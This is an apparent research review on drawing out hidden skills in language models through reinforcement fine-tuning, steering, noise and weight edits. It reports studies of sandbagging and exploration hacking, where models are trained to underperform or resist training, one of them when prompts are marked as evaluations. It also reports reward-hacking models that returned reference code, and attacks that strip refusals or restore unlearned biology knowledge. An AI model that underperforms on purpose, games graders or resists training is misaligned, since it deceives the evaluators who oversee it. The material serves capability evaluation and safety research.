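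The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, works against exploration. Many training programs subtract β × ln(p/p₀) from an attempt's reward, where p is the model's current probability of the attempt and p₀ is its probability before training. This keeps the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to please the grader. But it also limits how far training can raise the success rate. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and the model starts with success rate s, the best policy under the penalty succeeds at the rate

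s × e^(1/β) / (s × e^(1/β) + 1 − s)

With β = 0.2, a model that starts at 10% can reach about 94%, but one that starts at 0.1% can reach only 13%. With β = 0.1, the second model could reach 96%. A fixed penalty could therefore work well for most customers and still leave a rare skill mostly hidden. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts open-weight models, publishes its default coefficient, 0.001, which is far too small to cause this problem. It also lets customers choose among three training algorithms. OpenAI, Azure and Bedrock offer no such setting, so an evaluator whose run levels off can't check whether a penalty was responsible.

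### What the reward can depend on

RFT does offer partial credit, and OpenAI recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve. But partial credit can lead training in the wrong direction. Hang and Zhou report that Cosine, a company that builds coding agents, first gave GPT-5 points just for trying things, and the model began to optimise its coding style and tone instead. Cosine switched to rewarding only code that passed the tests, and used larger batches and more computation to avoid batches with no successes. This worked because GPT-5 already solved some of the problems. For a skill that almost never appears, the evaluator may have to start training with a flawed partial score, then switch to a strict one.

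A grader cannot see the model's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, it receives the answer as text or structured data, any tool calls, and audio. Microsoft (2026) suggests using a model grader for "reasoning quality", but on these services that presumably means an explanation in the visible answer. The model could reach the answer some other way and then write a good explanation.

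An experimenter running a custom loop could reward a promising step in the reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. If a model finds the right approach to a long proof but makes an arithmetic error at the end, the experimenter could reward the approach so that it isn't penalised along with the error. The experimenter could also penalise reasoning that contains a plan to underperform, though the model might learn to follow the plan without writing it down.

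### Many turns and live tools

Tasks like hacking and research take many steps, and each step depends on the result of the last. The standard RFT instructions cover listing tools and grading the model's calls to them, but not running those tools during training. Grading one call at a time may miss most of the skill, because a model that can write a plausible first command may still be unable to use the output.

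The lack of tool use during training used to be the most serious gap between RFT and a custom loop, but providers have narrowed it. Hang and Zhou describe a version called Agent RFT, in which the model can call tools on the customer's own servers throughout an attempt, and another server returns the reward at the end. Each attempt has its own identifier, so the customer can match its tool calls to its final answer. Agent RFT was the first time OpenAI let models interact with the outside world during training. Customers must request access through an OpenAI account director. Microsoft advertises a similar, invitation-only service for GPT-5.

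The customer examples in Hang and Zhou's talk show that a provider-run service can train a strong model on long tasks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained a model to find the files that a code change would affect. It ran each attempt in a separate virtual machine so that commands in one could not disturb another. About 100 examples improved the score by five points, and 1,000 improved it by ten. Another company used about 100 prompts to train GPT-5 to write fast programs for graphics processors. Early in training the model cheated, sometimes by returning the reference code. The company read the attempts, identified seven ways of cheating and gave each a reward of zero. OpenAI chose these success stories for a talk to customers, and none involved a deliberately hidden skill.

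Amazon goes further for its own models. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that Nova Forge subscribers can run each full attempt on their own servers, including every exchange with the environment, and then send it to Amazon for training. They control the sampling and the reward, while Amazon computes the weight updates. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) announced a simpler service that trains a model in the customer's agent environment and rewards the full sequence of its decisions. An evaluator with access to one of these services no longer has a good reason to prefer a custom loop just for live tools.

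### Changing where the model starts

A curriculum helps with rare skills because it breaks one unlikely success into several likelier ones. Suppose a task has three stages and the model gets through each with probability 10%. It completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts on average, so 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If the model instead starts with the first two stages already complete, 81% of groups contain one. Once the model has learned the last stage, the experimenter can start it from the second stage, and later from the first.

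A custom loop can make these changes automatically as the success rate rises. An RFT customer can instead paste the completed stages into the prompt and ask the model to finish the task, then run a second training job from the tuned model with less of the solution supplied. This is slower but should capture much of the benefit. It requires someone who can write the first two stages, and it may fail if the model treats pasted text differently from its own work.

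Demonstrations solve the same problem more directly. A custom loop can add the SFT loss on some demonstrations to the reinforcement loss at every step, so the model trains on good answers even when all its own attempts fail. OpenAI's service allows only one method per job (supervised, preference or reinforcement), but the customer can instead put a worked example of a similar problem in every RFT prompt, provided it doesn't give away the answers. The tuned model may then depend on the example, but that is acceptable in an evaluation because she can include it in the test prompts too.

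With a custom loop, an experimenter can save the model after every update and restart from any copy with different settings. If the model stops exploring at step 40, she can go back to step 35 and raise the temperature. RFT customers have only the checkpoints that the service saved. But a provider can offer earlier starting points that someone with only the finished model's weights lacks. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) offers early checkpoints from several phases of Nova's training. An evaluator could use one from before the model learned to refuse requests, or before it learned whatever made it underperform.

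### Has anyone measured the difference?

OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS describe their services without comparing them to a custom loop on the same model and task. The closest comparison is a trial by TensorZero, which makes software for running fine-tuning jobs. It compared RFT on o4-mini with the original model and with SFT for data extraction, coding and customer service. RFT lowered performance in at least one case and cost 100 to 700 times as much as SFT on datasets of the same size. The trial gives customers some reason to try SFT first, but it doesn't show whether a custom loop would have done better.

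Nobody outside the provider can run the ideal comparison on a closed model, because it requires the weights. An outsider could run it on an open-weight model by training one copy through a managed service and another with a custom loop. Both runs would need the same number of attempts, because if the custom loop won using ten times the computation, that would be little evidence of the value of control.

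### Approximating reinforcement learning with repeated jobs

Customers without RFT can build a slower version of it from ordinary fine-tuning. They sample answers from the model, grade them, train on the best ones and repeat with the tuned model. With pass/fail rewards, the first round closely resembles a policy-gradient update. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't make failures less likely, but customers can get some of that effect from preference tuning, by pairing a success and a failure on the same prompt.

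In a custom loop, the customer samples and grades answers herself, so she can use human experts, other companies' models or a live practice network as graders. She can add demonstrations to the training file and choose harder prompts for each round. She can also include a hint in the prompt when she samples an answer, then remove it from the training example so that the model is trained to answer without it. If the hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the same number of samples yields a hundred times as many successes to train on.

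The burden comes from the number of jobs. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 rounds, each with 16 attempts at each of 40 prompts, for a total of 32,000 answers. A custom loop could do this in one continuous run, which would take about 13 hours at the speed of OpenAI's sample log. With a separate job for each round, the evaluator has to upload a file, pass a data screening, wait for training, pass a safety check and deploy a model 50 times. If each job takes two hours, much of it spent on screening and other overhead, the jobs alone take 100 hours. A limit of four jobs a day would stretch the work to 13 days.

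One blocked job can also stop the training run, because the evaluator needs the latest model to write the next round of answers. If each round has a 98% chance of passing both checks, and the rounds are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is only 36%. For a dangerous skill, a block probably becomes more likely as the model gets better at it. The evaluator could return to the previous model and change the data, but this would steer training away from the behaviour she wants to measure.

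Fewer, larger rounds reduce the burden. Five rounds of 6,400 answers need only five jobs, or about ten hours. Larger rounds also help at the start, when successes are rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, a round of 640 answers has a 53% chance of containing no successes, while a round of 6,400 would contain about six. But with five rounds the model improves only four times before its last round of sampling, instead of 49. A reasonable plan is to begin with a few very large rounds and make them smaller once successes become common. These figures assume particular job times and pass rates, so a customer should time one small job before planning the rest.

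Repeated jobs work poorly for models that hide their reasoning. If z is the reasoning and y is the visible answer, the probability of a complete attempt splits into two parts:

ln p(z, y | x) = ln p(z | x) + ln p(y | x, z)

Reinforcement learning has to make both the successful reasoning (z) and the answer (y) more likely, and the model works out what to do in the reasoning. A customer who samples from the model receives only the answer, so she can't put the reasoning into her training file. For an average attempt in OpenAI's sample log, she would have only the last 46 tokens, about 1.4% of the text. Training on those alone teaches the model to state an answer without practising the work that led to it.

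RFT avoids this problem because the provider has the hidden reasoning. A customer without RFT could ask the model to write its working in the visible answer and train on that, which might be enough for short problems. On hard problems, the model may still do the important reasoning in the hidden part, and repeating the fine-tuning job would not reinforce that reasoning directly.

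## How reliably does reinforcement learning bring out hidden skills?

Rewarding a locked model's better attempts has recovered most of its hidden skill in some experiments and none in others. The outcome depends mainly on whether the model ever makes a good attempt, and researchers have now trained models that avoid making good attempts.

### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the same kind of locked models they had unlocked with SFT. This time they assumed the evaluator could recognise a correct answer but had no good demonstrations. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0.

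The researchers used two main methods. In expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems once each, and they fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, choosing at random between ties. They did this 50 times, always sampling from the latest version of the model. In each of 12 rounds of iterated DPO, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and they trained it on the pairs in which only one answer was correct. They also tried PPO, but found it difficult to get working.

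Both main methods recovered most of the hidden skill on writing programs and on explaining the mistake in a program. They did worse on competition mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B there, which is very bad at such problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. The researchers also locked some models to produce random tokens from a fixed distribution, whatever the question. As one would expect, reinforcement learning found nothing to build on. (One of these models did score above chance after its first round of DPO. The researchers were surprised, and suspect that the training had disturbed the lock.)

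A low success rate leaves both methods with little useful training data. If the model solves 10% of problems, expert iteration finds about 64 correct answers among 640, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, it finds about six, and the other 58 training examples are failures. Iterated DPO needs one success and one failure on the same problem, which happens with probability 2s(1 − s) if the success rate is s. Out of 1,100 problems, that gives about 198 usable pairs at a success rate of 10%, 22 at 1% and two at 0.1%.

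Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning access is enough to start using such methods. An API customer could run them as the repeated jobs described in the previous section, at least on a model that shows its reasoning.

### Imperfect graders and mediocre demonstrations

An evaluator may have a grader that is only roughly accurate, or a few demonstrations that are only fairly good. Greenblatt and colleagues tested both cases.

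For programming, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating of each answer replaced the pass/fail score. The model improved faster at first but later got worse, because the programs GPT-3.5-Turbo rated highest were not always correct. For explaining mistakes, each explanation was scored by its similarity to a reference explanation, which also sped up training but didn't change the overall result. A rough grader therefore seems useful early in training, as long as the evaluator also checks progress against a stricter measure.

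The demonstrations helped more. The researchers took models that imitated Pythia-1B and fine-tuned them on a few answers from the larger Pythia-7B before reinforcement learning. The models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. But the researchers had to stop the fine-tuning earlier than the validation score suggested. One plausible reason is that longer training on a mediocre teacher makes the model's attempts more uniform, which gives reinforcement learning less variation to learn from.

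This combination should suit an evaluator whose experts can write only passable answers, because the demonstrations just have to get the model to succeed some of the time.

### Models that avoid good attempts

Jang and colleagues define exploration hacking as a model strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Their formal definition requires that the model almost never produce the attempts that training is meant to reinforce, even though it is capable of producing them. They suggest that success with a similar prompt, or after a small change to the model's weights, is a sign of that capability.

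The signs of exploration hacking can vary with how much the model holds back. If it avoids every good attempt, the reward stays flat and training appears to have failed. A model could also let its reward rise for a while and then level off below its true ability. An evaluator would probably find this more convincing, since it looks just like a successful run reaching the model's limit. A model could also earn full reward while avoiding only the kinds of answer that would change its values, but that matters more for safety training than for measuring skill.

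To see whether resistance was possible at all, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, to underperform in particular ways, then tried to recover the lost performance with GRPO. The tasks were proxies for knowledge of dangerous biology and the ability to do AI research, two kinds of skill that a model might hide.

| Task | How the model underperformed | Result of reinforcement learning |
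|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (writing fast programs for graphics processors) | A prompt told it to | Back to normal within 100 steps |
| KernelBench | Trained to write plausible but incorrect programs | Well below normal for over 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons) | Picked any wrong answer | Rose from 25% to over 50% |
| WMDP-Bio | Picked the shortest answer | Stayed flat |
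| BigCodeBench (general programming), weak lock | Added subtle bugs when the task mentioned safety-testing software | Rose to two or three times its starting score |
| BigCodeBench, strong lock | The same | Stayed flat |
| WMDP-Bio with a search tool | Made useless searches when the prompt was marked as an evaluation | Accuracy fell |

The clearest result is on BigCodeBench, where the model passed about 65% of test cases without the mention of safety-testing software and only about 20% with it. The strongly locked model's score stayed low throughout reinforcement learning, even when the researchers tried other learning rates, batch sizes and sampling temperatures. Its performance on ordinary tasks remained high during training.

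In the search-tool experiment, the model got worse at answering even though correct answers earned the largest reward. It also got a smaller reward for using the tool, and it learned to search more often, but for things like "biology studies" when the question was about a particular virus. On questions without the evaluation mark, the same model learned to answer better. An evaluator who looked only at tool use would have thought the training was going well.

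### Why some strategies held up better

Jang and colleagues think consistency explains much of the pattern. A model that always picks the shortest answer gets the same score on every attempt at a given question, so GRPO has no score differences to learn from.

This explanation is probably incomplete. The shortest-answer model followed its rule only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the model that picked any wrong answer. If attempts were independent, all four in a group would follow the rule 41% of the time for the first model and 81% for the second, so the shortest-answer model should have given training more variety to work with. It may also have had an advantage because the shortest answer is sometimes correct. On those questions, the grader rewarded the model for following its rule, whereas it never rewarded the other model for following its own.

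Larger groups of attempts per question made resistance somewhat harder. With eight attempts, the shortest-answer model still resisted in most runs, but in one it stopped resisting after roughly 500 steps. An evaluator who had ended training at 400 steps would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

Jang and colleagues also found that training was harder to resist on the programming tasks than on the multiple-choice questions, because a program can earn partial credit by passing some of its tests. Giving partial credit is therefore one of the easier precautions a customer of a reinforcement fine-tuning service can take.

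### Demonstrations, monitors and noise

SFT removed the underperformance that reinforcement learning could not remove. In the search-tool experiment, the researchers trained the locked model on 2,560 examples of good tool use, half of which carried the evaluation mark. After 10 steps, its accuracy on marked questions rose from 80% to 98%, the same as the unlocked model after reinforcement learning. The locked model also recovered within 60 steps on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses.

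On BigCodeBench, the demonstrations came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. The researchers kept the half of its answers that passed the most tests, about 5,000. The weakly locked model recovered fully in about 80 steps and the strongly locked one in about 100. It is encouraging that a weaker model's answers were good enough, although filtering them by test results will have removed many of its mistakes.

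These conditions are much more favourable than most evaluators will have. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only a handful of demonstrations, while Jang and colleagues used thousands and did not report how few would have worked. They also warn that a teacher with a different style, or one that passed only 5% of tests, might have given a much worse result. Some of their demonstrations included the cue that made the model underperform, and an evaluator who doesn't know the cue might leave it out.

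The researchers also tested whether they could detect when the models were failing on purpose. They asked GPT-5 mini to rate how suspicious each answer looked, based only on the program and a short justification. It reliably distinguished the locked model from smaller Qwen3 models that were just less capable, and did only slightly worse with minimal instructions on what to look for. Monitors that read the model's reasoning also worked well, unsurprisingly, because these models openly planned their failures there. An API customer could use the first kind of monitor but usually not the second.

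Someone with the weights can also add random noise to them, which should make an honest model worse. On BigCodeBench, small amounts reduced the locked model's performance on ordinary tasks but temporarily improved it on the tasks where it was underperforming. Larger amounts ruined performance on both. The same test also revealed the lock on the biology questions. However, this was a fairly easy test, because the researchers added noise only to the adapter they had trained to create the lock. With a real sandbagger, nobody would know which weights to disturb.

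### Why the two studies disagree

Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models (2024) could reach a correct answer by chance, whereas Jang and colleagues' models (2026) followed rules that steered them away from one. Even so, reinforcement learning struggled with the 2024 models when successes were rare, and it worked on the 2026 models when the lock was weak or came only from a prompt. In both studies, it recovered a skill only when the model produced enough good attempts.

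The training methods also differed. Greenblatt and colleagues used expert iteration and DPO, Jang and colleagues used GRPO, and neither team tried the other's method on its own models. Expert iteration, which keeps rare successes and discards most failures, might have done better on the models that resisted elicitation.

The obstacle was finding successes to reinforce, probably not the penalty for moving away from the starting model. On BigCodeBench, Jang and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.04. By the formula in the previous section, that is weak enough for even a success rate of one in a million to rise to nearly 100% with enough training.

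The researchers had the weights and ran their own training loops, so a restrictive service did not cause the failures. But they did not reward varied attempts, which they list as future work, or start the model from partly completed solutions. These controls are a large part of what an API customer lacks, but nobody has yet shown that they defeat exploration hacking. The study also covers only one family of models at one size, and more computation or a different algorithm might have succeeded.

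### Do ordinary models resist training?

Researchers had to train these models to resist. Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading commercial models would resist without such training. They told the models that they were undergoing reinforcement learning and gave them varying amounts of further information, up to an explicit suggestion to underperform on dangerous topics.

With only the basic information, the models mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers out of concern for safety. When the prompt explicitly suggested underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Because the prompt recommended it, these drops mostly show that the models could underperform deliberately.

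A second experiment hid the information in files that the models could find while working. Across 12 models, a judge model classified 23.3% of attempts as exploration hacking when the files explained everything, and 17.9% when they gave only the basics. The second figure is higher than the first experiment might suggest. Many models reasoned about the training and then answered normally. Neither experiment involved actual training. To defeat a real training run, a model would have to underperform on nearly every attempt, so resistance in a fifth of them would not be enough.

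### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

Most published results on reinforcement learning for dangerous skills come from small, artificially locked models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports on a model built for real use, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. Before its release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, to find out what an attacker might achieve after downloading it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

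They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, by contrast, anti-refusal training lowered most models' scores.

For biology, they then trained the model with a web browser, and it learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. The training questions came from public and internal biology datasets, and from laboratory protocols where OpenAI's o3 model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they gave the model a terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

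The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-answer questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though it was trained specifically for that task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals.

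The hacking scores barely changed. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases. It usually failed because it misjudged time limits, gave up too early or mishandled its tools. In simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps together, it solved nothing without hints.

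The researchers also tried SFT on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, but it made no difference. They also had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. Demonstrations had worked very well on password-locked models, and the most likely reason they did nothing here is that gpt-oss was already using the skills it had.

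OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its o3 model. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two scored about the same on average. On hacking, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" risk in either area. For biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

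An API customer would struggle to copy the two steps that helped most, removing refusals and training with a live browser. But the study doesn't show how close OpenAI's researchers came to the model's limit. The model had no password that would reveal its full ability for comparison, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

### Uncovering a skill or teaching a new one

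When reinforcement learning improves a model's performance, the model may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it during training. Researchers disagree about how often each happens.

Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models solved more when k was large.

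For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each one within 256 attempts. Training then raises its success rate to 80% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%, but with 256 attempts it now solves only the first problem, which it could already solve before training.

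There are two main replies. One is that success over many attempts can be luck. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99% of the time, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. The other is that most training runs are too short to teach much. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for over 2,000 steps and reported that it could solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

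Both sides are probably right about different situations. A short run on a model that already succeeds sometimes will mostly make those successes more common. A long run can build on them, as each new ability makes further ones easier to reach. But training doesn't always make even existing successes more common, as the hacking results for gpt-oss show. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with about 367 attempts at each, but their training did little to make it succeed more often.

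When deciding whether to release a model's weights, the kind of gain may not matter much, because an attacker could run the same training. It matters more if the evaluator suspects sandbagging, because honest models also improve under reinforcement learning, as they did with SFT in the auditing game. Jang and colleagues' unlocked model, for example, learned to use the search tool better. The evaluator should therefore train a trusted model of similar ability in the same way and compare the gains. If the trusted model improves by 12 points, a 15-point gain in the suspect model is very little evidence about whether it was holding back, but a 40-point gain is good reason to investigate.

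## What do activation steering and weight edits add?

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model through its answers. Someone with the weights can also directly change the activations while the model runs (activation steering) or change the weights without any examples (a weight edit). On some locked models these methods recover as much hidden skill as fine-tuning does, but on others they recover almost none. They are most useful for checking a fine-tuning result, because the simplest versions can't teach a model anything about the task. If one of those versions still raises the score, the model probably had the skill already.

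### How steering works

Suppose a model does badly when a prompt looks like a test and well otherwise. To steer it towards good performance, an evaluator would take four steps:

1. She runs perhaps 40 questions through the model twice, once in conditions where it tries and once where it underperforms. Each time she records the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token before the answer.
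2. She averages each set of activations and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector v that points from underperforming towards trying.
3. On new questions, she replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength of the push.
4. She measures the task score at several layers and strengths, and compares it with the score without steering.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activation is (5, 1) when the model tries and (1, 1) when it underperforms, then v is (4, 0). With α = 1, an activation of (2, 3) becomes (6, 3).

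A steering vector must be strong enough to affect the model's output, but not so strong that the model writes nonsense. The right strength varies by layer because some layers have much larger activations than others, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scales the vector by the average size of the activations at each layer.

A linear probe uses the same kind of recorded activations, but it combines them in a weighted sum to produce a score, such as how likely the model is to be lying. The probe doesn't change the model's answers, so it doesn't elicit hidden capabilities. An evaluator might learn from it that a result of 40% is suspicious, but not whether the model could have reached 50% or 90%.

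### Why random noise might help

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that, unlike steering, doesn't need examples of the model trying. They added a small random number to each weight, drawing it from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and ran the test again. They repeated this for about 100 values of σ up to 0.01, beyond which the models became incoherent, and for five sets of random numbers. They measured the improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

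Adding noise should make a model perform worse if it isn't sandbagging. Tice and colleagues hypothesize that in a sandbagging model, noise sometimes disrupts the underperformance before it does much damage to the underlying skill. This is plausible for a model that has been told to answer wrongly. It has to work out the right answer, keep track of the instruction and then give a different answer, so if noise disrupts either of the last two steps, it may give the right answer instead. A model that imitates a weaker one might never work out the right answer, and noise would then be less likely to reveal it.

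Noise also does more harm on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task about 90% of the time. If noise lowers the success rate per step to 99%, it completes the task only about 37% of the time, and that drop could easily hide any benefit.

### Steering against fine-tuning

Hofstätter and colleagues made the first broad comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested password-locked models and a harder, "circuit-broken" kind, which is also trained to divert its activations whenever the password is missing. According to Le and colleagues' summary of the results, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skill, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks, and steering failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

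Le and colleagues think steering failed because of how it was done. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. Their method, reference-grafting, sets the activation's position along the vector to a fixed value:

h → h − (h·u)u + tu

Here u is v scaled to length 1, h·u is the activation's position along u before the edit, and t is the average position when the model is trying. In the two-number example, (2, 3) becomes (5, 3), and any other activation also gets 5 as its first number. The evaluator writes the same value for every question, so the edit can't contain the answers.

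The exact value matters because these locks behave like a switch. In one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the position averaged −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance, then rose steeply around +31. Moving the position to zero recovered only about a third of the hidden performance on average. An evaluator who added half the difference would bring a typical activation only to +20 and might conclude that steering didn't work. Adding the full difference at several layers could overshoot because the additions accumulate, while setting the same position repeatedly does not.

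The choice of layers also affects how much grafting recovers. On three password-locked models, grafting at five well-chosen layers recovered 97% to 100% of the gap, compared with 74% to 82% at five random ones. Grafting at every candidate layer of Llama 3 8B recovered only 45%, probably because so many edits disturbed the rest of the model's computation.

When these choices were made well, grafting matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. It also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' own Mistral models, but only 44% on a Gemma model. On code, it recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models built for programming. On a general-purpose Qwen model, it recovered 39% and lowered its score when given the password by 22 percentage points.

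The multiple-choice locks were probably easy to unlock. One had a gap of 98 percentage points, so the locked model could have answered at most 2% of questions correctly, whereas guessing among four options would score about 25%. To score that low, a model has to recognise the right answer and avoid it, and an evaluator would find the score suspicious without looking at any activations. A sandbagger that imitates a less capable model may have no single mechanism to reverse. The code locks did imitate a weaker model, so the success there is more encouraging.

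### When the lock adapts

Grafting recovered 99% of the gap on the plain lock, but it made the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built slightly worse. More elaborate fixed edits also failed. Circuit-breaking training diverts the activations again at later layers, so a correction made at one layer doesn't last.

Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on those models. It did better on the two original circuit-broken models from *The Elicitation Game*, where Niyigaba and colleagues used it to reach 58% accuracy on one and 29% on the other. Writing the first words of the model's reply for it gave 61% and 25%. Adding noise gave almost zero accuracy on both.

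Scoring only the answer letter can hide this kind of failure. On one of the original circuit-broken models, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. A model would have to write usable instructions to help someone make a pathogen, so evaluators checking for that ability should test steered models on written answers.

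### Finding an honest example

Grafting requires activations recorded while the model is using its hidden capability. In most of these tests, the researchers got them with the password. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples were enough, but an evaluator of a real model has no password.

She may be able to use examples from a harmless task. When Le and colleagues recorded locked and unlocked activations on school science questions, the resulting vector recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Within one kind of lock, the vector seems to reflect whether knowledge is being suppressed, not which knowledge. But this still required unlocking the model on the science questions, and a version that used no password recovered only about 28%.

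A steering vector made by prompting a model to underperform and then to try recovered approximately none of the performance gap on models that had been trained to underperform. It was almost at right angles to the vector from trained underperformance, so moving an activation along one barely changed its position along the other.

*Activation Flow* (2026) uses correct answers to construct the missing activations, so it doesn't need the password. With 40 correct answers, it raised average accuracy on six locked models from 5% to 85%. Honest versions of the models scored 92%, so it closed about 92% of the gap between locked and honest models. Fine-tuning reached 88%. An evaluator who has the correct answers can therefore do about as well with an ordinary fine-tuning service, at least on this kind of question.

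Niyigaba and colleagues combined the two approaches. They recorded which attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, tended to be active together. When a prompt told the models to underperform, the heads became less coordinated within their usual groups. The researchers found the heads that had changed most, switched them off, and then trained small adjustments to them on a few correct demonstrations. The table gives average MMLU scores over five runs, with standard deviations.

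| Model, prompted to underperform | Unmodified | Weight noise | SFT | Adjusting selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 24% | 33% ± 3 | 68% ± 9 | 71% ± 3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 27% | 56% ± 8 | 64% ± 19 | 70% ± 1 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 47% | 46% ± 8 | 62% ± 7 | 64% ± 4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 17% | 41% ± 19 | 74% ± 12 (adapter) | 77% ± 2 |

The average gains over SFT are small, but the results vary much less from run to run. An API customer can get part of that benefit by repeating the training job. On the two password-locked Mistral models where SFT did poorly, adjusting the heads reached about 52%. Five correct examples in the prompt did as well or better, so even there the researchers' access to the internals added little over prompting.

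### Recovering unlearned knowledge

These experiments all used models that had been deliberately made to underperform. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied suppressed skills instead. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried to restore it in 65 versions of the model.

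Five of their attacks searched for a prompt that would work on any question. Two others used the model's gradients to search for a change to its activations, which is similar to steering but more aggressive. One removed the weights that seemed to matter least, and three fine-tuned the model, including one that used only ordinary Wikipedia text. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for some of the unlearning methods. The original model scored 70%.

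| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR held up best, but it had made the model's writing much less fluent. Representation rerouting is the technique behind circuit-breaking. The best prompt attack recovered about 5% of what rerouting had suppressed, while the best attack on the model itself recovered about 91%.

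Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt. It also matched or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 versions. Part of the gain could have come from learning, because the training texts were biology papers. But on six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still in the model.

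The strongest method was one that services sell, which is fairly good news for an API customer, though a provider's safety screen might well reject the training file. Perturbing the activations was more useful for prediction. Versions that were vulnerable to it also tended to be vulnerable to prompts, so an evaluator can treat its success as a warning that someone may yet find a prompt that works. Che and colleagues tested this by predicting the success of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four could include attacks on the weights and activations. All 65 versions came from one small model, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

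### How much does noise recover?

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, noise raised the scores of sandbagging models on every combination of model and test. Most of these models had been prompted to answer wrongly. Their improvement ratios ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3, compared with 1.0 to 1.14 when the same models were trying. Two password-locked models improved by factors of 3 and 5 without the password, and never improved with it.

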